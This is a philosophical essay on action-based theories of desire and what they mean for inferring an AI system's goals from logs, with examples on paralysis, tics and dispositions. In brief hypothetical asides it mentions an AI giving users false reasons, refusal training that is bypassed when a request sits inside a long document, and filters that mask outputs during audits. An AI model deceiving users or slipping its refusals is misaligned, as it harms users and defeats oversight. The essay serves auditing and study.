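# Inferring an AI system's goals from its behaviour, and where action-based definitions of desire fail

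## The question, and the definition of wanting as a readiness to act

Inferring an AI system's goals from its behaviour means using a record of what the system did to work out what, if anything, it wants. Developers face this problem when a model under test does something nobody asked for. Auditors and regulators face it when they have to decide whether such an incident was a mistake or the pursuit of a goal. Their evidence is mostly logs of the inputs the system received, the actions it took, and any text it produced. The human form of the problem is much older, and philosophers treat it as part of the theory of desire. Most of them hold, or assume, that wanting something is being ready to act to get it. If they are right, someone with good enough records of behaviour has nearly everything needed to judge what a system wants.

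In 2023, Park and colleagues built a group of language-model agents, which are language models set up to take actions in steps, for example by using software tools. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent spent its day in a series of conversations, and a party gradually took shape. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper that asks, among other things, whether such agents have beliefs and desires, points out that without the goal, little unifies those conversations or explains the party.

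Someone who read only the log of conversations, without the description, could conclude that the agent wanted a party, wanted company, or wanted to please whoever it was talking to. They could also conclude that it wanted nothing and was producing the kind of talk that its text made likely. Choosing among these conclusions requires some view of what wanting is.

### Desires, dispositions, policies and rewards

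Philosophers use "desire" for wanting in the broadest sense, from craving gin to having world conquest as a goal, and they dispute whether all of this is a single state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts with a desire's usual effects. If Nora wants tea, she will typically make herself a cup. If she can't have one right away, she will typically feel an urge for it, find the thought of tea pleasant, keep returning to that thought, and judge that tea seems like a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects make up the desire and which only accompany it. On most theories, the thing wanted is a state of affairs. Nora's full desire might be that she drinks a cup of tea soon, in which case owning a cup she never drinks would not satisfy it.

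A disposition is a readiness to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the standard example, a glass's disposition to shatter when struck. A fragile glass that sits untouched in a cupboard for a century is fragile the whole time. Two objects with the same uneventful past can therefore differ in what they would do. This makes dispositions hard to infer from a log, which contains only what happened.

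Machine-learning researchers use a similar but more exact notion, the agent's policy. A policy gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, for every situation and every action. Since it covers situations that never come up, it amounts to a complete table of the agent's dispositions to act, with a probability for each. A log of the agent's behaviour is a sample from that table, and it usually includes a few situations many times and leaves out most of the others. Software has an advantage over people here, because the observer can often run the system again in a situation of their choosing and fill in another row.

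A reward function (or utility function) assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent what an agent is pursuing, whereas a policy describes what the agent does. Engineers also use "reward function" for the score they train a system on. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a system trained on one score may end up pursuing something else. The observer with the log is looking for the reward function that represents what the system pursues now.

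### From trying to get to being disposed to act

The usual starting point is a remark by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe: "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." Taken as a definition, this would mean that Janet wants a yellow mango if and only if she is trying to get one. But she can want one without trying to get it. For example, she might crave a mango when she has none left and is unwilling to go to the shop.

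The natural repair is to replace trying with being disposed to try. Janet would get a mango if it were more convenient, and she has that disposition even while she sits. This gives the simple version of the action-based theory: to want *p* is to be disposed to act to bring *p* about.

The repaired definition counts too many things as desires. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering, so the definition implies that she wants to stutter. It also gives the wrong result when someone acts on a false belief. Suppose Janet wants a mango and believes there are some in the fridge, when they are in a bowl on the table. She is disposed to walk to the fridge, but doing so won't get her a mango. An observer who inferred her desires only from what her actions actually lead to would have to say that she wants to stand in front of an open fridge.

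Both problems suggest adding the agent's beliefs to the definition. On this belief-mediated version, to want *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring *p* about. Janet's desire for a mango is then a readiness to go to the fridge, go to the shop, or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks mangoes are. She may not act on that readiness, because she wants something else more or is asleep, but this definition requires her to have it if she wants a mango.

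Michael Smith is the philosopher most closely associated with this version, and he set out its background in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). The line of thought descends from David Hume's view that a belief on its own never moves anyone to act. In lecture notes on the article, *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (2009), Holton explains that for Smith a desire's functional role is just a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. A desire need not involve a feeling. Some desires, such as hunger, may normally come with a characteristic feel, but many do not, and even a hungry person can lose track of the feeling when distracted.

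Robert Stalnaker gave a closely related definition in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, which the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes. He wrote that to want *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *p* about if one's beliefs were true. Unlike Smith's definition, this doesn't require the agent to have a separate belief that a particular action leads to a particular result. The difference is slight but somewhat useful when the agent is not a person.

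In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now describes the desires people have for things in themselves as made up of affective as well as motivational dispositions. Such a desire for *p* includes being disposed to feel pleased at the thought of *p* as well as being disposed to act for *p*. This is a real concession from the person the encyclopedia associates with the action-based definition. His test for being an agent is still behavioural and undemanding. Agents are beings whose behaviour is complex enough to warrant explanation by desires and by beliefs about means to ends, and his examples include adult humans, infants, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects.

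### Desires as states with a job

Another version keeps the link with action but doesn't require a desire to actually dispose anyone to act. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that desires are states whose function is to produce certain results. One reason for the change is a case from Dennis Stampe, in which a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a particular way will make her double fault, and the belief itself makes her serve that way. She doesn't want to double fault, but the belief-mediated version implies that she does, because she is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault. The function version avoids this result because causing double faults is not the function of her belief.

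The other motive is that desires can be frustrated. A desire has many effects, and only some of them satisfy it. A desire to go to Lima might lead someone to buy a ticket, miss the flight and spend the night in an airport hotel. Papineau argues in *Is Representation Rife?* that if the content of a desire were simply whatever it characteristically causes, every desire would be a desire for its satisfaction or for the things it produces when frustrated. That is absurd, so Papineau looks at the effects a desire is supposed to have rather than those it does have. The biological purpose of a desire for ice cream is to make a person eat ice cream, and that remains its purpose even when the shop is shut.

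"Supposed to" must be defined without referring to desires, and Papineau defines it by history. A trait has the function F if it is present now because earlier versions of it produced F and selection favoured them for it. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines functions by the past mainly because definitions based only on what a thing does now fail for things that cannot perform their function. A malformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. The history does not have to be evolutionary. No gene codes for a desire for ice cream, and Papineau allows that a state can acquire its function through learning, which is a process of selection within one lifetime.

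That last allowance could extend the account to trained machines, if training is the right kind of selection. But two systems could behave identically from now on and still have internal states with different functions, because their pasts differ. On this version, an auditor therefore needs the training history as well as a log of behaviour. Even with that history, Papineau acknowledges, a state can have a series of functions, each leading to the next. The human desire for sex has the function of leading to sexual activity, and also to conception and offspring, since evolution would not have favoured it otherwise, yet people often want just the sex. Following Karen Neander, he picks out the one function that is peculiar to the trait itself. A state in a trained network would likewise have several candidate functions: giving a correct answer, giving an answer that graders approve of, and raising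 the training score.

### Why the theory appeals, above all to an observer

The theory is appealing partly because it clearly distinguishes wanting from believing. Philosophers describe the difference as one of direction of fit, meaning that a belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas the world should change when it doesn't match a desire. This is a metaphor, and philosophers disagree about its literal meaning, but Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their introduction to the collection *The Nature of Desire*, observe that the standard reading is about motivation, so that a person whose desire doesn't match the world should act to remove the mismatch. The action-based theory fits this reading because it defines desire as a disposition to act in this way.

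A desire also explains actions. In Holton's example, someone keeps standing on another person's foot because they want to hurt that person and believe that this does. The desire and belief give their motivating reason, which is different from the reason they have to get off, a matter of what they ought to do. It is also different from a fact such as their being drunk, which may explain why standing on a foot struck them as the best way to hurt somebody. Investigators of an AI incident need the same distinctions, because a software fault can explain an action without being one of the system's goals. They also need evidence of causation, because a desire and a belief can fit a log perfectly without having helped produce it. To explain an action, the desire and belief must have caused it in the right way, a condition Holton credits to Donald Davidson.

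People often want things that conflict, and the theory can allow for this. In *Desires and Dispositions*, Ashwell (2009) gives the example of wanting coffee for the taste but also wanting to refrain for the sake of sleep. She argues that one thing can have conflicting dispositions at once, and that having conflicting desires involves having such dispositions. So seeing someone leave coffee untouched doesn't show that they didn't want it.

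Readiness to act also defines the strength of a desire. One desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent is disposed to act on the first when it believes it can satisfy either but not both. Decision theorists, beginning with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to turn many such comparisons into a numerical scale, provided that the agent is minimally rational. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and would just as soon have B for certain as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. On a scale where A is 1 and C is 0, B is 0.7. With enough choices of this kind, an observer can construct a utility function without asking the agent how it feels.

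The numbers are somewhat suspect even for humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire describes someone who wants a child named Cecilia to do well. This person is more disposed to act for Cecilia's benefit when cheerful and wide awake than when low or sleepy, and more disposed to act for a benefit now than for one in a month. It seems wrong to say that they care about her less when sleepy. The desire's ability to influence action varies instead, and a scale built from choices will mix that ability with the strength of the desire.

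The theory is very convenient, though, for an observer who has only behaviour to go on. Holton traces its standing in psychology to the broadly behaviourist drive to define mental notions by something measurable, so that desires "earn their scientific keep" by showing up in action. Economists turned the same thought into revealed preference theory, which holds that an agent's actions reveal what it prefers. Holton finds this attractively hard-headed, but asks in passing whether words don't have some role as well. That question becomes a serious difficulty with language models, because they do nearly everything by producing text, and the same output contains both their reports about what they want and the commands by which they act.

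The popularity of the motivational view should not count for much in its favour. Lauria and Deonna call the view the main dogma about desire, which philosophers since Hume have mostly presupposed and seldom defended in detail. They contrast it with an older view, traceable to Aristotle, that to desire something is to see it as good. A theory can become standard because it is useful to people who can only see behaviour, even if it is not true of desire.

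### Three claims about behaviour

An observer who infers "it wants *p*" from "it keeps doing things that lead to *p*" may be relying on any of three claims, each of which needs its own support.

The weakest claim is that behaviour is evidence of desire. Taken literally, Anscombe's remark means only this, since a sign of a thing need not be the thing itself. Almost every theory of desire can accept it. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, show how much can be argued from this claim alone. They assume that someone who has a desire is disposed to do what she believes will satisfy it, and they treat dispositions as important evidence about what would satisfy a given desire, but they explicitly do not assume that desires are dispositions. They even allow that the link may be contingent or may hold only for certain kinds of agent, which is a major reservation for anyone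 who hopes to apply it to machines.

The action-based theory makes a bolder claim, that the right dispositions to act constitute desire. Once an agent has them, there is no further fact about whether it really wants the thing. If so, a system that would act as if it had a goal in every situation, including those that never arise, has that goal. But a log records only a sample of the system's behaviour. Even someone who fully accepts the theory has to infer the dispositions from that sample, so the log is still only evidence for them too.

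A further claim, identification, is that behaviour is enough to settle *which* desire an agent has. Grant and Phillips-Brown's main example shows how this can fail. Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants some milk but that the milk in the refrigerator has gone off. Nothing blocks her way to the refrigerator, but she doesn't drink the milk. If drinking any milk would satisfy her desire, she would be disposed to do what she believes will get her milk, and the spoiled milk is the only milk she believes she can get. She has no such disposition, so her desire is narrower than the words "I want to drink milk" suggest, although the words are true.

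An observer could miss this for years, because as long as the milk was fresh, a log of Millie's behaviour would fit "wants milk" and "wants fresh milk" equally well. Only the spoiled carton distinguishes them. If the log covered only that evening and left out her remark, the obvious reading would be that she didn't want milk at all.

Beliefs make desires even harder to identify. If Janet walks to the fridge, she may want a mango and think there is one inside, or want cold water and think there is some inside. *AI Wellbeing* reports that many philosophers who define beliefs and desires by dispositions hold that neither can be specified without the other. To find out whether a language-model agent has either, they would have to check whether its dispositions as a whole are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. A single incident, however alarming, is far too little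 evidence to show this.

Neither claim implies the other. One can hold that dispositions constitute desire and doubt that anyone could identify a system's desire from a log of practical length. One can also think that desire is something else, perhaps a feeling, and still find behaviour a reliable guide to it in creatures whose feelings and actions go together. An auditor who only has to forecast what a system will do next may not need the word "want", because a good estimate of the system's policy is enough. Whether dispositions constitute desire starts to matter when the auditor reports that the system has a goal.

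### Three agents and some cheese

A simple invented example makes these differences easier to see. An agent stands midway between two places, left and right. On each trial, a piece of cheese appears in one of them with equal probability, and the agent can detect which. It then issues one command, "left" or "right".

The seeker heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 and goes the other way otherwise. The disconnected agent issues the same commands with the same probabilities, but they don't move it. The fixed-habit agent goes left with probability 0.8 wherever the cheese is.

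| Agent | Chance of "left" when cheese is left | Chance of "left" when cheese is right | Do commands move it? | Share of trials that end at the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Disconnected agent | 0.8 | 0.2 | No | 0 |
| Fixed-habit agent | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.5 |

The fixed-habit agent's success rate depends on where the cheese happens to be. The agent reaches it 80 per cent of the time when it is on the left and only 20 per cent of the time when it is on the right. The two cases are equally common, so the average is 50 per cent, the same as choosing a side at random.

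How the agents look depends on what the observer recorded. The seeker and the disconnected agent are indistinguishable in a log of commands, because they have the same policy over commands, but in a log of movements the disconnected agent does nothing. If the cheese were on the left in every trial, the seeker and the fixed-habit agent would look the same in either log, each going left about four times in five. A single batch of trials with the cheese on the right would distinguish them.

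Intuitively, the seeker wants the cheese, the fixed-habit agent does not, and the disconnected agent wants it but cannot act to get it. It is less clear whether the action-based theory can give these verdicts, because it faces two standard objections. The disconnected agent illustrates the paralysis objection, that some agents seem to want things they are not disposed to do anything about. The fixed-habit agent illustrates the tic objection, that people are disposed to produce some behaviours, such as a stutter, without seeming to want to.

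## Agents that may want things but cannot act

If the disconnected agent wants the cheese, only its commands could reveal it. In the paralysis objection, critics of the action-based theory go further and consider agents that issue no commands at all. They conclude that wanting cannot be a readiness to act.

1. If the action-based theory is true, anything that wants *p* is disposed to act to bring *p* about, or at least to do whatever it believes will bring *p* about.
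2. There could be agents that want things although they cannot act.
3. Some of those agents would have no disposition to act.
4. Therefore the action-based theory is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The agents only have to be possible, because a theory of what wanting is should cover every agent there could be. So a defender of the theory has to either deny that such agents want anything or insist that they are disposed to act. People who think that desire is a disposition to act plus something else, such as a feeling, face the same choice, because they also think that wanting requires the disposition.

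### Cut wires, damaged controls and Weather Watchers

Agents can be unable to act in very different ways. In the mildest case, the agent issues commands but something downstream blocks them, as with the disconnected agent or a person who tries to move her legs after a spinal cord injury.

Damage to whatever produces the commands is worse, because the agent can no longer even try to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire attributes to the philosopher Galen Strawson a case of this kind, in which neurological injuries have removed people's dispositions to act, but they can still be pleased or displeased by what happens. Whether any patient fits that description completely is an empirical question. Paralysis is not a uniform state. In *The phenomenology of agency and intention in the face of paralysis*, Cole compares people with spinal cord injuries, people who have had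 motor strokes and people with experimentally induced paralysis, and treats these as different experiences, each with its own effects on intention and agency.

The most extreme case is an agent that was never built to act. In his book *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground of their planet and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they have no physiology for behaviour and "are not even disposed to behave in any way." They can't perform mental acts either, so an image of snow may come to them, but they can't call one up. Strawson thinks a Weather Watcher may still want it to snow, even though it knows it cannot change the weather.

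Strawson stipulates the second and third premises, that the creatures have desires and that they have no dispositions to act, so the story is evidence against the theory only if a reader finds that combination coherent. Many do, but the method may prove too much. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers defeat the view of wanting as a disposition to act, then uses the same method against Strawson's own view, which ties desire to pleasure and displeasure. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who can no longer enjoy or dislike anything but still set standards for the weather and note when it meets them. On his account, to want *p* is to have the attitude that "Let it be the case that *p*" would express, and action and pleasure are only its typical symptoms. He concedes that "wanting" may not be the everyday word for this attitude when both are absent. A defender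 of the action-based theory could say the same about Strawson's original creatures.

### Desires that no action could serve

The same problem arises when an able-bodied agent wants something that no action could bring about. The standard example, from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, is wanting never to have been born. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *Three Faces of Desire*, most of his objections rest on cases like this, where it seems logically impossible to bring about what the agent wants.

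Schroeder also imagines wanting a committee to decide in his favour without his intervening. This example does not work, because wanting something to happen without one's help still makes one ready to act in certain ways. Trying to bring about the decision looks self-defeating, but Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in their chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, point out that he can refrain from interfering. If a well-connected uncle is about to make phone calls on his behalf, he can also ask the uncle not to.

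Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, gives harder examples, such as wanting something to have happened in the past, the sun to shine on some remote future date, or the universe to be made up in one way and not another. Milligan takes seriously the objection that these are closer to idle fancies than to desires. He separates helpless desires, which the person can do nothing to bring about, from whimsical ones, which are for something the person sees as having no value in itself and no part in a life going well. A bereaved person who wants someone back has a helpless desire that is not whimsical. This isn't a clean counterexample to action-based definitions, though, because grief tends to come with dispositions to act, even if the actions are futile.

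Milligan therefore needs an example of a serious desire that leads to no action, and he uses one about two friends. X has written a paper arguing that Torter, strange stuff detected on a distant planet, is water. His close friend Y has no interest in the planet but very much wants X to be right. Once Y understands the theory, he must also want Torter to be water. Milligan says this desire has a borrowed seriousness, since it matters to Y only because X does. Because Y doesn't care about the planet for its own sake, he has no frustration to relieve by gazing at the night sky.

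The example gives good reason to think that such desires are genuine, but it is less clear that Y has no disposition to act on his. If Y somehow came to believe that pressing a button would make Torter water, he might well press it. A defender of the action-based theory will say that this readiness is a disposition to act. Whether it counts as one depends on how dispositions work.

### Masks and finks

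On the simplest definition of a disposition, an object is disposed to do *M* in conditions *C* if and only if it would do *M* if *C* came about. By that definition, a paralysed woman is not disposed to walk to the fridge, because she would not walk there whatever she wanted or believed.

The definition fails for reasons that also apply to objects without minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions gives the example of a fragile glass in packing material. The glass would not break if struck, yet it still seems fragile. The packing is a mask, which stops a disposition from showing without removing it. A fink instead changes the disposition just when something is about to test it. C. B. Martin's example is a device attached to a dead electrical wire that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A reversed version of the device makes a live wire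 go dead at that moment, so the wire would not conduct if touched, although it is live until then.

An observer who tested the packed glass or the live wire would see nothing happen, although only the glass would keep its disposition during the test. An auditor of AI systems could face a similar problem. A filter that deletes a model's dangerous outputs is a mask. A service that switches to a different model whenever a request looks dangerous is more like a reversed fink, and the auditor's test never reaches the intended model.

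The natural reply to the paralysis objection is that paralysis masks a disposition to act, which means it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. Milligan accepts this, although he rejects the action-based theory. He says that paralysed people do not lack dispositions merely because they are paralysed, and that their situation is frustrating partly because they have dispositions that don't lead to actions. He also counts a disposition to try as a disposition to act. On that reading, the theory of masks is hardly needed for an agent whose commands fail downstream. The disconnected agent tries for the cheese on 80 per cent of trials, as a log of its commands would show, so it can easily count as wanting the cheese under the action-based theory. The objection therefore needs a different counterexample.

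Damage to the command system is a harder case, because the agent makes no attempts to act and the supposed mask is inside the agent. One reason to call the packed glass fragile is that an exact copy without the packing would break. This comparison fails when the mask is part of the object, because an exact copy would have the mask too. Some philosophers conclude that internal masks and finks are impossible. Handfield, for example, holds in *Unfinkable dispositions* that a dispositional property cannot be finked from within.

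Randolph Clarke disagrees, and thinks someone can have a disposition even when something else about them blocks it. He describes a strong man with an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. He also recalls a childhood football game in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He thinks he was disposed to carry the ball all the way, but was also disposed to drop it, and the second disposition interfered with the first. Sungho Choi replies that this reasoning leads to absurd conclusions, such as that aluminium is disposed to rust and healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, and is protected only by the skin of oxide it forms. A healthy bird has weight, and stays up only because it can fly.

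Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, offers a way to tell these cases apart. He argues that "disposed to break when dropped" doesn't pick out a single property, because it leaves out the circumstances. A metallurgist testing metal rods at 10 to 20 kelvin may say that one of them is disposed to break when dropped, then deny this when she sorts the same rod in her kitchen. She is right both times, and the rod hasn't changed. Dispositions also differ in how reliably they show themselves. Someone might count as disposed to carry the ball all the way if he manages it in 30 per cent of attempts, and as disposed to drop it if he does so in 20 per cent, so he can have both dispositions in the same circumstances. But if being disposed to fly requires the bird to stay up in nearly every case, it can't also be disposed to fall in the same circumstances, though it probably is disposed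 to fall in a vacuum.

Kittle's test gives different results for different kinds of paralysis. A woman given a drug that suppresses all movement for an hour is disposed to go to the fridge in circumstances without the drug, and those circumstances are ordinary. But if an injury has destroyed the tissue that forms commands, she would stay still in any circumstances that left her unchanged, and would act only if a surgeon rebuilt part of her. The masking reply therefore covers broken connections and temporary suppression, but becomes doubtful as the damage becomes permanent. It does not help with the Weather Watchers, who never had a command system that could be masked.

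### How far triggering conditions can stretch

Every disposition has triggering conditions, the conditions in which it shows itself. A defender of the theory could count the surgeon by adding "if she had a working command system" to the woman's conditions, and could add "if it had a body" to a Weather Watcher's. With enough additions, anything that wants *p* will be disposed to bring *p* about.

These additions make it too easy for a thing to count as having a disposition. Milligan observes that he would then be disposed to create universes whenever he was transformed into a deity with that power. To prevent this, Strawson requires that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition not include turning that thing into an agent. Without this constraint, a heap of chemicals matching those in Milligan's body would share his disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, provided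 someone first organised the heap into a person like him. The constraint seems to rule out the appeal to giving Weather Watchers bodies, but it still allows some changes in the agent. Milligan applauds only when he believes that the opera has ended, and forming that belief is a change in him.

Milligan thinks that this still allows too much. He suggests that Gandhi would have tried to commit serial murder if he had come to believe that it was desirable and that the conditions for it were right, yet it would be absurd to infer that Gandhi had a murderous disposition. Milligan therefore excludes from the triggering conditions any change in the agent's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which actions would bring about a desired outcome. Someone who would act only after such a change now has only a disposition to form a disposition. Judging by Milligan's citation, Smith (1998), in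 *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, seems to have regarded that distinction as a quibble. Milligan answers that ethics needs it, because a person disposed to murder is corrupt, whereas a person who could be brought to acquire that disposition is at worst morally weak.

The part of the constraint about desirable outcomes looks right, because a test that first changes what an agent cares about reveals little about what it cared about before. The part about means is much less convincing. Suppose Janet wants a mango but has no idea where to find one. If she learned that there was a bowl of them on the table, she would go to the table, and a person who didn't want a mango would not. The two already differ before either learns about the bowl. Milligan's constraint awkwardly implies that Janet is not yet disposed to go to the table. It also excludes by definition what the belief-mediated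 version takes desire to be, a readiness to do whatever one comes to believe will work. Gandhi's case does not support the part about means, because the belief that would have made him a murderer is about what is worth doing.

Without the part about means, Y's desire that Torter be water no longer counts against the theory, because Y is already disposed to press the button if he thinks it works. The same goes for wanting never to have been born. Someone who wants this is disposed to do whatever they might come to believe would bring it about, even if a moderately sensible person will never believe that anything would. Widening the conditions this far lets the theory account for helpless desires in agents that can act, but not for the desires of the Weather Watchers, who cannot act.

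### Whether Weather Watchers only wish

Döring and Eker hold that anyone who desires *p* must be disposed to act in whatever ways that person takes to be conducive to *p*, where acting includes speaking and mental acts such as imagining. They claim only that this disposition is necessary for desire and allow that desire may involve more, so they do not count themselves as action-based theorists. But they too need an answer to Strawson, and their answer has two parts.

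They begin by granting the Weather Watchers dispositions to act. Wendy, a Weather Watcher, is strongly in favour of a snow shower and averse to rain. Compare two statements about her:

- If Wendy thought that imagining snow would help to bring snow, and could make herself imagine things, she would imagine snow.
- If Wendy thought that imagining rain would help to bring rain, and could make herself imagine things, she would imagine rain.

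Wendy can't make herself imagine anything, so neither situation can arise. The standard logic of such conditionals would then make both statements trivially true. Döring and Eker reasonably reject that logic, because the statement about snow seems true and the one about rain seems false. Something about Wendy as she is now must make one true and the other false, and they take it to be a disposition that can never manifest.

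They then argue that Wendy doesn't desire snow anyway. On their view, nobody can desire *p* while being sure that nothing they could do in any possible situation would help to bring *p* about. This requirement is weak, because a person can meet it without having any particular action in mind, and while undecided about whether anything would help. But the Weather Watchers are sure that nothing would help, and so is Schroeder's ancient mathematician, who wants pi to be irrational, so they have wishes rather than desires. English grammar gives this some support, because "I wish that I had been there" is fine and "I want that I had been there" is not. Döring and Eker acknowledge that this evidence isn't decisive, since a grieving person can naturally say "I want him back!"

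Strawson could respond by changing the story so that his creatures are undecided about whether they influence the weather. They would then pass the test for desire. But on Döring and Eker's view, they would still have dispositions to act that they cannot manifest, so they would not be a counterexample. Döring and Eker's argument therefore depends less than it first appears on denying that Weather Watchers have desires, and mostly on the case of Wendy and the snow.

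That case may break Strawson's constraint, because it supposes that Wendy can do something, which comes close to turning her into an agent. But Döring and Eker treat the ability to act as one of the background conditions that must hold before any disposition can show itself. Wendy also differs from the heap of chemicals, because her attitudes already determine that she would choose snow, while nothing about the heap now determines whether the person made from it would clap or boo.

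But the only reason to accept the statement about snow and reject the one about rain is the information that she favours snow. This is a problem for anyone who says that the desire *is* the disposition, because her favouring snow seems to come first and to explain what she would do. Döring and Eker avoid the problem because they claim only that desire and the disposition always go together. Of the agents considered so far, the Weather Watchers are the ones the action-based theory handles least well. Its defenders can call the Weather Watchers' attitudes wishes, or they can credit them with dispositions that nobody could ever detect, but the second option removes the theory's main attraction for an observer with a log.

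### Blocked outputs, missing tools and stored weights

Most AI systems that fail to act are much easier to study than Wendy. For example, a developer might run a language-model agent behind a filter that deletes every command before it reaches another machine. This is the same problem as with the disconnected agent, and the remedy is to record the model's text before the filter deletes it.

Training a model to refuse certain requests puts the obstacle to action inside the model. Whether the training has removed a disposition or only masked it depends on the circumstances, as one would expect from Kittle's argument. A model might refuse a request 99 per cent of the time in ordinary conversation but only 40 per cent of the time when the same request is buried in a long document. Such a model is clearly disposed to comply when the request is in a long document, though it would be a stretch to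 say the same of conversation. Someone who tested only conversations would miss this disposition.

A model without tools can produce text but cannot run programs, send messages or change files. It still differs from a Weather Watcher, because producing text is an action. A chatbot that wanted a file deleted could ask the user to delete it, or give false reasons why the user should, though it would have few other ways to get what it wanted.

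When a developer does connect tools, the model may begin to behave as if it had a goal. The tools might have revealed a goal that already existed, or they might have created an agent with a new one. The constraints on triggering conditions help to decide which. Telling a model that it can now delete files is like telling Janet where the mangoes are, and what the model then does is fair evidence of what it was already disposed to do. A prompt that also instructs it to protect the company's profits at all costs changes what counts as a desirable outcome, and Milligan's objection applies in full. The party-planning agent built by Park and colleagues took its goal from its written description, so there would be no reason to expect the same model to plan a party without that description.

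An auditor can turn Wendy's two conditionals into a practical test by giving the model several neutrally described tools, each of which could serve either of two outcomes. If the model steers toward the same outcome with all of them, it probably had the preference before it had the tools. If the outcome changes with the wording of the instructions or with the software that runs the agent step by step, the preference more likely belongs to the assembled system, and the model alone had at most a disposition to adopt whatever goal its instructions supplied.

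A model's weights, the numbers that training has set and that determine how it responds, are an even stranger case, because they are just a file when nobody is running the model. The file is more like the glass in the cupboard than a sleeping person, whose brain is active. Unlike the heap of chemicals, it is already organised, and for a given prompt it fixes the probability of every output. It therefore has dispositions, as a glass does. It is much more doubtful that the file wants anything, because the model may pursue one goal under one prompt and the opposite goal under another, so nothing in the file need count as *the* goal until someone runs it in a particular way. If the model pursued the same outcome under nearly every prompt, there would be a stronger case for saying that the file contains the goal and that running it only reveals it. Nobody can give a Weather Watcher a body to see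 what it would do, but a developer can test the weights by running them on an isolated machine.

### Before reading inaction as indifference

If a system has the chance to do something alarming and does nothing, an auditor should check whether it could have shown a desire to act before concluding that it had none. The system needs a working route from its outputs to the log. It also needs some reason to think that acting would help, since under the belief-mediated version of the action-based definition, an agent that wants *p* but thinks every available action is useless will do nothing about it. Telling a model in its prompt that it is in a simulation with no working tools could produce that kind of inaction. Formal scores can mislead in the same way, because at least one measure of goal-directedness is zero for every agent that cannot influence the outcome.

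An invented example shows how much it matters whether the route works. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50 per cent probability that a system wants a certain outcome. A system that wants it takes each opportunity to pursue it with probability 0.8, as the seeker does, and an indifferent system never does. The system being audited takes none of five opportunities. If the route certainly works, a system with the desire would take none of them with probability 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.00032, so the auditor should lower the probability of the desire to about 0.03 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the route was blocked throughout. A system with the desire would then take none of the opportunities with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or just over 0.1, and the probability of the desire falls only to about 9 per cent. It would stay at about 9 per cent after a thousand more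 missed opportunities, because a system with a blocked route would miss those too.

It is therefore better to instruct the system to pursue the outcome than to collect more trials with empty logs. The tools, filters and logging should stay the same. For the reason Milligan gives, the system's behaviour under that instruction doesn't show what it wanted before, but it does test whether an attempt to pursue the outcome would appear in the log. If the log is still empty, the setup probably has a fault, and the earlier empty logs were no evidence of indifference.

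## Tics, habits and other outputs that may not be wanted

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and infer a desire from something a system merely tends to do. Critics say the action-based theory builds this mistake into its definition of desire, because if a desire is only a readiness to act, people want everything they are ready to bring about, including their stutters and tics.

The tic objection applies to fewer views than the paralysis objection. Döring and Eker, for example, claim only that a desire requires a disposition to act, so they can accept that some dispositions to act are not desires. The objection is a problem for anyone who thinks the disposition is enough, including any auditor who infers "it wants this" directly from "it reliably does this".

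### Stutters and double faults

The woman with a stutter is a counterexample to the simple definition but not to the belief-mediated version, because her stuttering doesn't depend on any belief about how to stutter. If she became convinced that cold water makes people stutter, she would not drink it to make herself stutter.

The fixed-habit agent is similar, since it goes left with probability 0.8 wherever the cheese is. Suppose it goes left in eight out of ten trials with the cheese on the right. That result is 4,096 times as likely from the fixed-habit agent as from the seeker, so it is strong evidence against a desire for cheese, but it doesn't rule out a desire to be on the left. An observer could test for that by swapping the effects of the two commands and letting the agent learn about the change. An agent that wanted to be on the left would start issuing "right", while one that only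 had a habit of issuing "left" would keep doing so.

Stampe's nervous tennis player is a harder case, because his belief that a serve will make him double fault helps to produce that serve. A defender of the belief-mediated version can point to the word "whatever" in its definition. The player knows that hitting both serves over the fence would also make him double fault, but he isn't disposed to do that. A critic might answer that his desire to win holds him back, but that desire should hold him back just as much from the serve he dreads. A hidden desire to double fault therefore doesn't explain why he makes one error and not the other.

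The function version handles the tennis player better, but it has trouble with another kind of belief. Some philosophers, including John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, think that judging something to be good can move a person to act without a prior desire, as when a parent goes to a school meeting just because she thinks she should. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a judgement might be doing its proper job when it moves her, in which case the function version would wrongly count it as a desire. Followers of Hume can reply that no belief moves anyone by itself, but that reply depends on their theory of belief, and an observer with a log could not distinguish the two explanations.

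### The man who turns on radios

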